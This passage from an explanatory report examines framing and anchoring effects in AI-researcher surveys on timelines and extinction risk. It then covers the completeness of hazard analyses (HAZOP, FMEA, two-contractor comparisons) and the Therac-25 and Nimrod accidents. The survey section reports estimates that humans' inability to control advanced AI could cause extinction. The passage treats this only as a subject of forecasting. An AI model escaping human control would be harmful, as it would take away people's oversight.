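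The company's choice of baseline makes one memo feel more natural than the other. If the team counts from the present, when all 600 children are exposed, every fix looks like a gain. If it counts from its own rule that no child uses an adult account, a fix that leaves 400 children exposed looks like 400 losses. Writing out both outcomes is still good practice, but a team shouldn't expect it to remove the baseline's influence.

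### When will machines outperform people?

Surveys of AI researchers show how much wording matters when nobody can look up the answer. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. Given the survey's age, the differences between its forecast dates matter more here than the dates themselves. One milestone in the survey was *high-level machine intelligence*, the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

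Half the researchers saw fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50, and estimated the chance that machines would reach the milestone within each period. The other half saw fixed probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and estimated how many years would pass before the chance reached each level. The first group put a 50% chance 34 years away, and the second put it 17 years away. The survey's headline date, 2047, combines the two groups' answers, although nobody knows which form of the question gives better answers.

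Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT, the combined forecast moved 13 years closer. The wording alone made a difference of 17 years, so someone who compared two surveys without checking how the question was worded could mistake a change of wording for a large change of opinion. Here the change of opinion was real, because even the later of the two 2023 answers, 34 years, was sooner than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

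Other researchers answered a question about the *full automation of labour*, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2116, 69 years later than the date forecast for machines being able to do every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022.

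Grace and colleagues do not know why the gap exists, and the questions differed in more than one word. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first estimated when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then did the same for a job that would be among the last to go. That last date may have acted as an anchor, since full automation cannot come before it. If so, the question about occupations moved the estimates partly by making people think of obstacles, which might have improved the estimates.

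A question's wording can also get lost when other people repeat a result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the 69-year gap as a framing effect, but describes high-level machine intelligence as the ability to do most human professions as well as a typical human. That is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply, and it would make a long gap before full automation sensible.

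Some changes of wording have no clear effect. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when AI systems would have subjective experiences. Some respondents estimated the probability of this happening by given dates, while others estimated the dates by which it would reach given probabilities. The median forecasts did not differ significantly, though they diverged more for distant dates. Researchers who were given dates put the median chance at 70% by 2100, while those who were given probabilities reached 90% by the same year. The second group could not answer "never", which may have made their dates earlier.

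The newest survey is hard to compare with the one from 2023. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, about 35% chose "somewhat slower" or "much slower", but that survey asked which rate of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity and offered no option to stop. Opinion may well have shifted in three years, but we can't measure the shift by comparing the two percentages.

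### How likely is extinction?

The 2023 survey asked about catastrophe in four ways. Everyone answered the question about overall impact, and each person also saw one of three questions about extinction. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) give the full wordings and results in the preprint of the same paper.

| What the researchers judged | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
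| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The medians are close together, and AI Impacts, the group behind the survey, takes this as a sign that the result is robust. But extinction from losing control of AI, in the second row, got a higher median and mean than extinction from AI advances in general. These answers are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The gap between the means is larger than chance would usually produce, and the 2022 survey had a gap in the same direction. Support theory predicts such errors, because a named cause is easier to imagine than "AI advances".

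The low mean in the last row may have to do with the number of categories. Respondents to that question had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. An even split gives each outcome 20%, whereas an even split between extinction and no extinction gives 50%. The drift towards an even split would push the last row below the others. Respondents also had to assume that the technology will exist, which should have raised their answers. Another possible explanation for the low mean is that some researchers don't count disempowerment as extremely bad. The survey did not test these explanations against each other.

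People who reuse a question often change it. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) used the wording in the first row, but told people to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded" and replaced the blank space with seven ranges. Only one range lay wholly below 5%, and the middle one was 40–60%. Before the talk, the median answer from 89 people at a Harvard book event was in that middle range. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so self-selection could explain most of the difference from the researchers' 5%. Kestin and Soares list the added assumption and the ranges among the other possible reasons.

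### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest wording effect in this field comes from a project that Karger and co-workers ran in 2022. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, estimated the chances of various catastrophes and tried to persuade one another. A related survey put similar questions to college graduates. Some answered in percentages, while others read examples of unlikely events and then answered in the form "1 in X".

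According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the change of wording moved the estimate by a factor of 750,000. A factor of that size separates 5% from 1 in 15 million. AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes one of the examples, a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. The experiment therefore changed the answer format and introduced an anchor at the same time. The "1 in X" format makes it easy to write down a very small number, and the lightning figure is far below anything most people would enter as a percentage. Nobody can tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

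If AI researchers are equally sensitive, their 5% might stand for some tiny probability. AI Impacts argues against this, because a person who thinks the chance is 0.0001% and feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if all those answers stood for tiny chances. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave figures similar to or somewhat higher than the rest, although they had presumably come across other unlikely events while thinking about it.

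These arguments work against the idea that people round a tiny probability up to 5%. They are weaker against the possibility that many people have no number in mind until they see the answer format, and then pick one that looks small on that scale. AI Impacts is right that the huge effect has apparently been seen only once, and that the answers in odds are not necessarily more accurate. The lightning example may have led people to answer too low.

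Among the tournament's participants, wording was not the main source of disagreement. Grace and colleagues list the median estimates that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

| Group | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| General existential risk experts | 4.75% | 1.9–14.0% |
| AI experts | 3% | 0.49–10.00% |
| Biological and nuclear risk experts | 2% | 1.00–4.03% |
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 0.10–0.75% |

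The AI experts' median was about eight times the superforecasters', and months of argument had not brought the two groups' estimates together. Their intervals overlap slightly because there were few AI experts, but the general risk experts' estimates were clearly separate from the superforecasters'. People could have stuck to their forecasts because they anchored on their first numbers or because they held on to beliefs after the support for them had weakened. They may also have had good reasons to weigh the same arguments differently. The tournament did not separate these causes.

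*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a later paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, suggests that part of such disagreement is about scope. Participants who attributed a smaller share of catastrophic risk to AI rejected the idea that AI is entangled with everything, and treated other routes to catastrophe as separate risks. Forecasters can count a pandemic that an AI system helped to start as an AI risk or a biological one, and that choice changes the estimate before anyone considers how likely the pandemic is.

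On a narrower question, experts and superforecasters in the same survey both gave a median chance of 50% that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Shortly after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension did not count because the models had already been released, though many people would call it a restriction.

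A summary can misstate what even a carefully worded question asked. The institute's expert panel, LEAP, had estimated what share of its own members would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid" scenario. The average answer was 23%, and the institute first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panelist who is certain that 23% of members will choose "rapid" would answer 23% while seeing no chance that a majority will choose it. After a writer called titotal criticized the summary in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the institute changed *Introducing LEAP* to match the question.

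### Are experts less exposed?

Knowledge of a subject seems to protect somewhat against anchoring. In the metastudy, people who felt they knew more about a subject anchored less. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the meta-analysis, also linked knowledge to smaller effects. At the Harvard event, 60% of those who had read or heard only a little about AI risk raised their estimate after the talk, while none of the ten self-described experts did and two lowered theirs. However, the audience was responding to arguments rather than an anchor, and ten experts is a very small sample.

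Expertise alone does not prevent these effects. The AI researchers who gave dates 17 years apart were experts. Palo Alto University's *Anchoring effects might have undesirable consequences* summarises about thirty years of experiments in which people making legal decisions followed prominent numbers when setting damages or prison terms, even when the numbers may have been arbitrary.

Knowing the quantity in question probably protects people from being swayed by a first number. A hydrologist knows roughly how long the Rio Grande is and can ignore a suggestion of 5,000 miles. An AI researcher knows how models work but has no record of past extinctions, and Grace and colleagues caution that their respondents have no special skill at forecasting. The chatbot's engineers are in between. They can probably resist an implausible figure for wrong explanations, which they measure every week, but probably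 not one for the number of children, which they have never counted.

### When an earlier score deserves weight

Moving towards a number is a mistake only if the number deserves less weight than it gets. A previous model's risk score usually carries information, because the new model shares much of its design and many of its users. Suppose the old chatbot scored 12 units, and the team expects the new version's true risk to differ from that score by about 4 units. A small new study puts the risk at 26, with an uncertainty of 8. If the two errors are independent, the standard method weights each figure by the inverse of its squared uncertainty:

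weight on old score = (1/4²) / (1/4² + 1/8²) = 0.8

The combined estimate is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 26, or 14.8 units. An experimenter who gave different old scores to different teams would measure an anchoring index of 0.8, far higher than the 0.35 in the earlier example, even though the teams had reasoned correctly.

The calculation is valid only if the two figures cover the same hazards. If the old score left out the risk to children and the new study included it, most of the difference between 12 and 26 comes from that missing hazard, but the formula treats it as noise. The product then meets the managers' limit of 15 even though its true risk is 32. The old score is still a sensible starting point for wrong explanations, leaked card details and copied essays, but the team has to estimate the risk to children separately and add it.

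## How many hazards trained teams miss

The chatbot team can estimate the risk to children only after someone has listed it. In the car experiments, people judged lists that someone else had written. Engineers who analyse chemical plants, military equipment and hospital procedures write their own lists, with training, detailed drawings and a set method. Researchers have checked such lists against accidents and against each other, and in most of their results the lists were between half and nine-tenths complete.

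The oil, gas and chemical industries usually look for hazards with a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), in which a team applies guide words such as "more" or "reverse" to each part of a design.

### A HAZOP, step by step

The New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011) describe the procedure that the Australian state expects for hazardous plants. Five to eight people study a drawing of the plant's pipes and instruments. They usually include the engineers who designed the plant, the manager who will run it and an independent chairperson. They might, for example, examine the pipe through which trucks unload ammonia into a storage tank.

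1. The process designer explains what the pipe is for and how it should operate.
2. The chairperson reads out a guide word. "More", applied to the flow, gives the deviation "more flow".
3. The team looks for causes, such as a valve that sticks open.
4. It works out the consequences, such as an overfilled tank.
5. It checks whether the existing safeguards, such as a level alarm, are good enough.
6. If they are not, the team records a problem and names someone to solve it.

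The team repeats this for each guide word, then moves to the next pipe. In practice, a hazard can drop out of the analysis at several points, although the department says the guide words ensure that the questions cover "every conceivable way in which operation could deviate" from the design.

The team discusses only the equipment inside the boundary marked on the drawing, so a fault in the truck may never come up. The boundary also limits which periods of operation the team considers. Plants are often more dangerous during start-up, shutdown and repairs. The department wants HAZOP teams to consider start-up and shutdown, but when Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten operating companies in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations*, they found that the companies handled these periods unevenly.

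The team also chooses its guide words, and the department warns that this choice strongly influences what the study finds. Rushton and colleagues say some guide words are so broad that teams find it hard to consider them properly, much as the students had trouble with "all other problems". MacGregor points out in *Results Matter* that a team going through the plant one part at a time may consider the failure of each pump and still overlook a power cut that stops several at once.

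Even when a team considers the right deviation, someone on it has to know what could cause it. MacGregor compared three real HAZOPs with the results of a rival method. In one HAZOP, the team listed five causes that only the plant's operations or maintenance staff could have identified, so a team of designers alone would have missed them.

Finally, the team can reject a cause as too unlikely to matter. Every team has to do this to finish, but it means judging a probability before anyone has estimated it. Teams often record only their key findings, so the minutes may not show which causes they rejected. A later reviewer then can't tell whether the team dismissed a cause or never considered it.

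A team could have used the same procedure to identify the child who uses the homework chatbot. Applying the guide word "other than" to "an adult subscriber asks a question" gives "someone other than an adult subscriber asks a question". But the team would still leave the child out if an engineer pointed out that only adults can hold an account and the others agreed that the case wasn't credible.

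### Checking lists against accidents

At a time when such tests were rare, Suokas (1985), in *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis*, had several teams analyse the same workplaces and compared their findings with each other and with accident records. Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, set out the three measures that came from this work:

reliability = hazards one team found / hazards found in the whole experiment

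coverage = hazards the method found / hazards found in the experiment that are of a kind the method looks for

validity = hazards in accident reports that the method found / all hazards in accident reports

HAZOP had 89% coverage and 71% validity. Its reliability reached 100% in only one of three experiments, and fell as low as 50% when the count included deviations and lasting unsafe conditions as well as hazards. In one case, the most experienced analyst found the fewest hazards.

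Coverage gives the most favorable results of these measures because it counts only the kinds of hazard that the method looks for, whereas an accident report can include hazards of any kind.

Suokas and Pyy (1988), in *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, collected 51 descriptions of incidents at seven Finnish process plants and 18 more from a data bank. They judged which contributing factors HAZOP and three other methods would have identified. The overall validity was 0.55, with 0.66 for physical equipment, 0.49 for human actions, and 0.33 for management and information. Nobody had carried out these analyses, and people who already know how an accident happened may be too ready to believe that a method would have predicted it.

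The low figures for people and management are plausible. Pasman and Rogers write in *HAZOP* that the method was known early on to be weak on human error and organisational failure. Newer methods such as STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) look for unsafe control actions and interactions as well as broken parts.

Hospitals often use *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), which lists how each component or step can fail and what would result. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the lists of two hospital teams with incidents involving the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. The teams had missed the type of failure behind nine of the 22 incidents. Seven of those nine were omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* describes a similar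 check on lung radiotherapy, where the local analysis had missed 13 of 38 incidents.

| Study | Method | Compared with | Share identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suokas | HAZOP | Accident reports | 71% |
| Suokas and Pyy | HAZOP and three others | Incident descriptions | 55% |
| Shebl and colleagues | FMEA | Hospital incident reports | 59% |
| Lung radiotherapy | FMEA | Radiotherapy incidents | 66% |

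Park, Pasman and Rogers (2018) state in *Does a HAZOP reveal to us all the hazards* that studies of this kind commonly find that teams identified only half of the important scenarios. That fits the table, but their statement may rest partly on the same studies, so it does not count as separate confirmation.

Accidents are a biased sample of hazards. Once a team has identified a hazard, the company usually adds safeguards, and the hazard then causes fewer accidents. The accidents that still happen come disproportionately from hazards the team missed, which makes the team's list look worse than it was. This bias matters for *Oversights and Omissions in Process Hazard Analyses* (Kaszniak, 2009), which draws on investigations by the US Chemical Safety Board. In MacGregor's summary of the record of 21 major accidents, failure to identify credible causes contributed to more accidents than any other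 shortcoming. The hospital figure is largely free of this bias, because the incidents dated from January 2006 to January 2009 and the teams did their analysis in 2009. Accident records can also make a team's list look better than it was, because they don't show that the team missed a rare catastrophe that has not happened yet.

### Two contractors with the same requirements

A new system has no accident record, so its developers need another way to estimate how many hazards they missed. One option is *capture-recapture*, which biologists use to count animals. They catch some animals, mark them and let them go. If a quarter of the animals in a second catch are marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of the population.

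For hazards, the first team's list does the marking. Let N₁ and N₂ be the numbers of hazards on the two lists, N₁₂ the number on both, and N the unknown total. The first team's share of the second list should match its share of all hazards, so N₁₂/N₂ = N₁/N, which gives

N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂

Caseley and colleagues applied this to a real purchase by the UK Ministry of Defence. Two contractors were competing to supply equipment for a vehicle or other mobile platform on land. Both worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. Both teams had experienced safety engineers, and they spent 344 and 350 hours on three tasks related to hazard identification. One independent auditor compared their hazard lists midway through the assessment phase. Another compared them at the end, without seeing the first auditor's results.

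| | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor 1's hazards | 45 | 40 |
| Contractor 2's hazards | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| On at least one list | 56 | 46 |
| Estimated total | 67.5 | 46.9 |
| Estimated number missed by both | 11.5 | 0.9 |
| Contractor 1's share of the estimated total | 67% | 85% |
| Contractor 2's share of the estimated total | 49% | 88% |

The midway figures are for the baseline system. With some proposed enhancements, which the ministry later abandoned, the lists had 46 and 40 entries, still with only 22 in common, and the estimated total was 83.6.

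Midway through the work, a trained and adequately funded team had apparently found only half of the hazards. The missed hazards were not obscure. For example, only one contractor listed excessive vibration, and only the other listed inadequate ventilation. By the end, each had apparently found more than 85%. The contractors were rivals, yet their final lists mostly matched, which is good evidence that lists improve with work.

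How much they improved is less certain. The number of entries in common rose from 22 to 35, but it could have reached at most 30 if Contractor 1 had only deleted five entries and Contractor 2 had only added eight. At least five of the new matches must therefore have another explanation. The contractors may have replaced or reworded entries, or the second auditor may have been more generous in matching them.

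Matching takes judgment. The auditors could easily pair "exposure to excessive noise" with "high audible noise level", although the second phrase might also refer to noise that gives away a position to the enemy. Matching was harder when one contractor wrote "human error" and the other had separate entries for stressful working conditions, inadequate training and inadequate technical publications. Every missed match lowers N₁₂ and raises the estimated total. Differences between the two designs have the same effect, because a contractor has no reason to list a hazard that its design doesn't have. Caseley and colleagues found that such differences explained some of the gaps.

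The two contractors gave the same severity rating to 23 of the 35 hazards they both identified, or about 66%. Their ratings differed by one level on seven hazards, by two levels on three, and by three levels on two, where one contractor rated the hazard negligible and the other rated it catastrophic. Most of the disagreements had a reasonable explanation, such as more toxic materials in one of the designs, but a buyer with only one contractor would have had no disagreements to investigate.

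### When both teams miss the same hazards

The formula assumes that the teams miss hazards independently. Caseley and colleagues give the example of one team that finds 30 hazards and another that finds 20, all of which the first team also found. The estimated total is 30, which suggests that the first team found everything, but the second team may have been hasty and found only the obvious hazards that any team would find.

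The size of this error depends on how much hazards differ in difficulty. Suppose that two teams work separately and have the same chance of finding any given hazard. Let p be the average of those chances across all hazards, and v their variance. For long lists, the estimate is then roughly

estimated total = true total × p² / (p² + v)

If every hazard is equally easy to find, v is zero and the estimate is right. Otherwise it is too low.

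Suppose a system has 80 hazards, 40 obvious and 40 obscure, and each of two teams has a 90% chance of finding each obvious hazard and a 10% chance of finding each obscure one. On average, each team lists 40 hazards, and about 33 are on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 40 / 33, or about 48, although the true total is 80. These lists closely resemble the contractors' final ones, so both contractors could have missed many obscure hazards even though the estimated total was 46.9.

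When two teams share a scope, a hazard outside it cannot appear on either team's list, and its absence does not change how much the lists overlap. If the homework company hired two teams and told both that the users were adult subscribers, the teams could produce identical lists that both omit the child.

Figures from Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, show how much the two kinds of completeness can differ. In one comparison of two teams, each missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other had found. If their omissions were independent, both teams would have missed only about one scenario in 400. But the firm also reports that more than 80% of the thousands of HAZOPs it has audited have a gap in their treatment of start-up, shutdown and other non-continuous operation. It considers this gap more important than all the other limitations of HAZOP. Two teams that both skipped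 start-up could easily agree on 95% of the remaining scenarios. The figures come from the firm's own experience, not a controlled study.

### Seven teams at an ammonia plant

*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) describes a larger comparison, the ASSURANCE project. Between 1998 and 2001, seven European teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant. It had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, a ship terminal and a station for trucks.

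The teams identified hazards in different ways. Some worked down from an unwanted event, as in a fault tree. Others started with deviations or broken parts and worked up, as in a HAZOP, or went through the plant with checklists of possible releases. The teams also meant different things by labels such as "catastrophic event" and "likely event". To shorten their lists, most teams dropped the scenarios with the mildest consequences, even if they were frequent.

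The teams selected scenarios that differed substantially in detail, but every team identified the most important hazardous events. This result is more reassuring than the accident studies, though the teams were far from independent. They used the same documents, visited the site together once, shared the answers to their questions and agreed on common assumptions. The project also left out detailed analysis of human and managerial factors, where Suokas and Pyy had found the lowest validity. Lauridsen and colleagues warn against assuming that teams would agree as well on accident prevention, because the methods differ greatly in how well they find hazards and ways to prevent them.

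The teams then estimated how often each accident in a common set would happen. Six teams calculated frequencies, and their answers for the failure of the arm that unloads trucks differed by a factor of more than 10,000. The range was about as wide for a break in one particular pipe, partly because the teams had drawn the boundary differently and assumed pipe lengths from 10 to 900 metres. They also used different failure data and considered different causes.

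Despite this, the six teams largely agreed on the ranking. Four ranked failure of the ship's unloading arm as the most likely accident, and in the project's comparison all six ranked a burst truck tank as the least likely. The seventh team counted how many independent failures, or *barriers*, stood between normal operation and each accident, instead of calculating frequencies. Its method put the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the ship's arm among the least likely, almost the reverse of the other teams' order. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute the difference to the method, which ignores how strong each barrier is.

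The six teams' agreement is somewhat reassuring for a company that only needs to know which hazard to tackle first. But the project had fixed the list of accidents that the teams ranked, so their agreement is no evidence that the list was complete. Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the scenario highest among the sources of uncertainty in the final risk figures, above every factor in the frequency estimates.

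### Scope, method or effort?

Most completeness figures mix two kinds of omission. A team can miss a hazard because its scope excluded the relevant equipment, people or period of operation, or overlook one that was within its scope.

MacGregor's third case comes closest to separating them. A HAZOP team examined a refinery unit that heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. Later, a team that shared only one member with the first reviewed the unit using *process flow failure modes*, a method in which the leader follows the flow through the plant and lists possible failures of each component before the meeting. The second review covered more equipment, so MacGregor counted the extra equipment separately.

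| | HAZOP | Second review |
|---|---|---|
| Causes listed for the same equipment | 688 | 1,470 |
| Of these, causes with no counterpart in the other review | 95 | 1,024 |
| Causes listed for equipment outside the HAZOP's scope | 0 | 425 |

The HAZOP team therefore missed 1,449 of the causes that the second team listed. About 29% of these concerned equipment outside its scope, and the other 71% concerned equipment it had examined. By this count, method and effort explained more of the missed causes than scope did. The scope omissions were quick to fix, however. The second team covered the additional equipment in only 1.9 days of meetings and made 29 recommendations about it.

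These numbers should be treated with some caution. Several causes can lead to the same hazard, so a team that lists half the causes may have found far more than half the hazards. MacGregor also runs an engineering firm and promotes the rival method. And some of the missing equipment may have been overlooked rather than deliberately left out of scope, since MacGregor blames crowded drawings for its absence.

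Lack of meeting time does not explain the difference in this case. The HAZOP took 12 days, while MacGregor estimates that the second review needed about 10 for the same equipment, not counting preparation. In one of the smaller cases, MacGregor suggests that the HAZOP team was tired or running out of time. It listed 38 causes in the first two sections of the plant, where the rival method produced 37, but only 20 in the last two, where the rival method produced 56. The remaining case showed no such decline.

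Further work can repair such omissions. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) examined 16 HAZOPs of similar oil and gas facilities in Indonesia. The lists of safeguards varied with the study leader's experience and became more complete when teams later repeated the analysis. Reports from daily work can also help. In *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, a safety officer checked whether each new problem staff reported belonged in the existing risk assessment.

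Omissions due to scope are harder to find by checking a list against reported incidents, because the people who check the list often adopt its scope. Shebl and colleagues retrieved 52 hospital incidents but scored only 22. They excluded incidents with continuous infusions of vancomycin because the hospital teams had excluded that treatment from their discussions. They also excluded incidents involving children or patients on dialysis, and reports that did not name either drug. This was a fair test of how well the teams had done their assigned job, but the resulting 59% measures completeness only within that scope. If the homework company scored its list only against complaints about adult users, the list might look nearly complete.

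Taylor, in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, asks analysts to know which types of hazard they have found and which they have not investigated, a more modest goal than listing every hazard. By that standard, the chatbot team would gain more from writing "we have not examined use by children" than from listing another fifty hazards for adults.

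## Accidents that followed from an early assumption in the safety analysis

The engineers who first analysed the Therac-25, a radiation machine for treating cancer, wrote in their report that any remaining software errors were "not included in the analysis". The machine later gave six people massive overdoses, at least three of them because of software errors. Investigators of crashes involving two aircraft, the Nimrod and the Boeing 737 MAX, also traced deaths to an assumption in the aircraft's safety analysis.

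### The Therac-25

*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the accidents from lawsuits and government files. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven Therac-25 machines, which could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. Making X-rays took a beam current about 100 times greater, and a turntable had to put a target and a filter in the beam's path. If the turntable was in the wrong position, that beam could kill the patient. The previous model, the Therac-20, had mechanical locks and independent circuits to prevent this, but on the Therac-25 AECL left much of this protection to software.

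AECL carried out its safety analysis in March 1983, some months after the commercial version became available. The analysis assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and that computer errors come only from faulty hardware or random interference. The fault tree gave "Computer selects wrong energy" a probability of 10⁻¹¹ and "Computer selects wrong mode" a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹. Both figures apparently covered only hardware faults, and the report justified neither. An outside reviewer could easily have missed that software errors were left out, because the fault tree already included computer failures.

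On this basis, AECL told hospitals that the machine could not overdose anyone. It kept to that position through most of the accidents.

| Overdose | AECL's explanation at the time |
|---|---|
| June 1985, Marietta, Georgia | The fault that the hospital's physicist asked about was not possible |
| July 1985, Hamilton, Ontario | A faulty switch that reported the turntable's position |
| December 1985, Yakima, Washington | Neither the machine nor its operator could have caused the injury |
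| March 1986, Tyler, Texas | An overdose was impossible, but there might be an electrical problem |
| April 1986, Tyler, Texas | A software error, which the hospital's physicist had helped to find |
| January 1987, Yakima, Washington | A different software error |

The machine's readings supported the wrong explanation because a large enough overdose overloaded the radiation detectors, which then showed a low dose. In Hamilton the display read "no dose", so the operator pressed the proceed key, four times in all.

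AECL could not reproduce the Hamilton fault. It suspected the switch, improved it, and told hospitals that the new design was better by "at least five orders of magnitude" (a factor of 100,000). Yet it told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it could not be firm about the cause. The physicist in Yakima later wrote that this improvement was one reason the staff had not believed their first patient was overdosed. The Hamilton accident had raised their confidence in the machine when it should have lowered it, so the share of the correction made, which is the measure used for lock-in, was negative.

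After the second overdose in Tyler, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, investigated with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. She had entered "x" for X-rays by mistake and quickly changed it to "e" for electrons. If an operator finished such a correction within about eight seconds, the turntable moved to the electron position while the beam settings stayed on X-rays. AECL's engineers could not reproduce the fault until Hager told them to type quickly.

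This discovery overturned AECL's claim that an overdose was impossible, but the company still planned to rely heavily on corrected software. Another accident followed in January 1987. The program skipped its check on the turntable whenever a counter returned to zero, which happened on every 256th pass. The FDA concluded that software alone could not ensure safety, and had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use until the company had added independent hardware protection.

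AECL's later safety analysis, finished in 1988, suggests that a wider scope would have caught the hazard in 1983. This time the analysts treated any combination of software faults as one event and gave it a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. They recommended ten hardware changes, above all locks to back up the software that controlled the beam. They did not need to know about fast typing or the counter to see that a software fault could cause an overdose.

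The new rate was crude, and Leveson and Turner doubt that one figure can describe every kind of software error. But it implied that failures would be far more common. If eleven machines each ran for 2,000 hours a year, a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour would mean about two software failures a year among them. If the 1983 figure of 10⁻¹¹ was also an hourly rate, which is unclear, the same machines would select the wrong energy about once in 4.5 million years.

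A wider fault tree would have identified the hazard, but it is less certain that AECL would have paid for the interlocks without being made to. In September 1985, a consultant hired by the Hamilton clinic recommended an independent device to check the turntable. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one in November, and the clinic's lawyer did so in January. AECL did not install it until after the later accidents. Review before the sale was also light, because the FDA required only a notification that the machine was substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

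### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod MR2 patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. In *The Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) examined the loss for the British government, paying particular attention to the aircraft's *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the Nimrod's safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

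The Nimrod safety analysis took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000. In passages quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*, Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

A long record is real evidence, but it has limits that a short calculation makes clear. If a fatal fire happens at a rate of r per flying hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−rT). That chance falls to 5% when rT is about 3, so a clean record of T hours is still compatible with a rate as high as

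r = 3 / T

If a fleet had flown 300,000 hours without a fatal fire, that record could not rule out a rate of one such fire per 100,000 hours. The calculation also assumes that the aircraft stayed the same. Risktec's *The folly of 'paper safety'* reports that the review blamed the loss on a combination of design flaws from 1969, 1979 and 1989. When work on the safety case began, the aircraft had flown with all three flaws for only about 12 years, so the earlier years provided little evidence about the risk of the combination.

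People who already believed the Nimrod aircraft was safe used its safety case to document that belief. The safety case missed the main danger, which was that leaking fuel could reach a hot pipe. In a later speech, *Zen and Safety Cases*, Haddon-Cave (2017) listed "prior assumptions of safety" among the faults of such work, along with too little input from operators, neglect of ageing, and audits that checked only the process.

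Risktec mentions several earlier incidents that were potentially relevant as contrary evidence and should have served as a "wake up call", but the conclusion changed only after the aircraft was lost. After a military board of inquiry, the government asked Haddon-Cave to examine the hazard analysis, the safety case, maintenance and the response to earlier incidents, going back to 1979, as Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* describes.

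In this case, a larger system boundary would probably have made no difference, because the pipe and the fuel system were already part of the aircraft that the team was supposed to analyse. The purpose of the work was too narrow, since a team that sets out to document safety has little reason to look for ways a fire could start. Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "Risk Cases", so that teams would at least start by asking what the risks are.

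Better work within the same boundary might have prevented the loss. Haddon-Cave concluded, in a summary reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, that proper skill, care and attention would have revealed the fire risks and prevented it. But conditions were poor, with funding cuts and a major reorganisation at the ministry between 2000 and 2005 and an outsourced safety case, as he described in a speech published as Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*. Four years of work and an independent adviser did not make up for these conditions, and a lack of critical review seems to explain the failure better than a lack of time.

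### The Boeing 737 MAX

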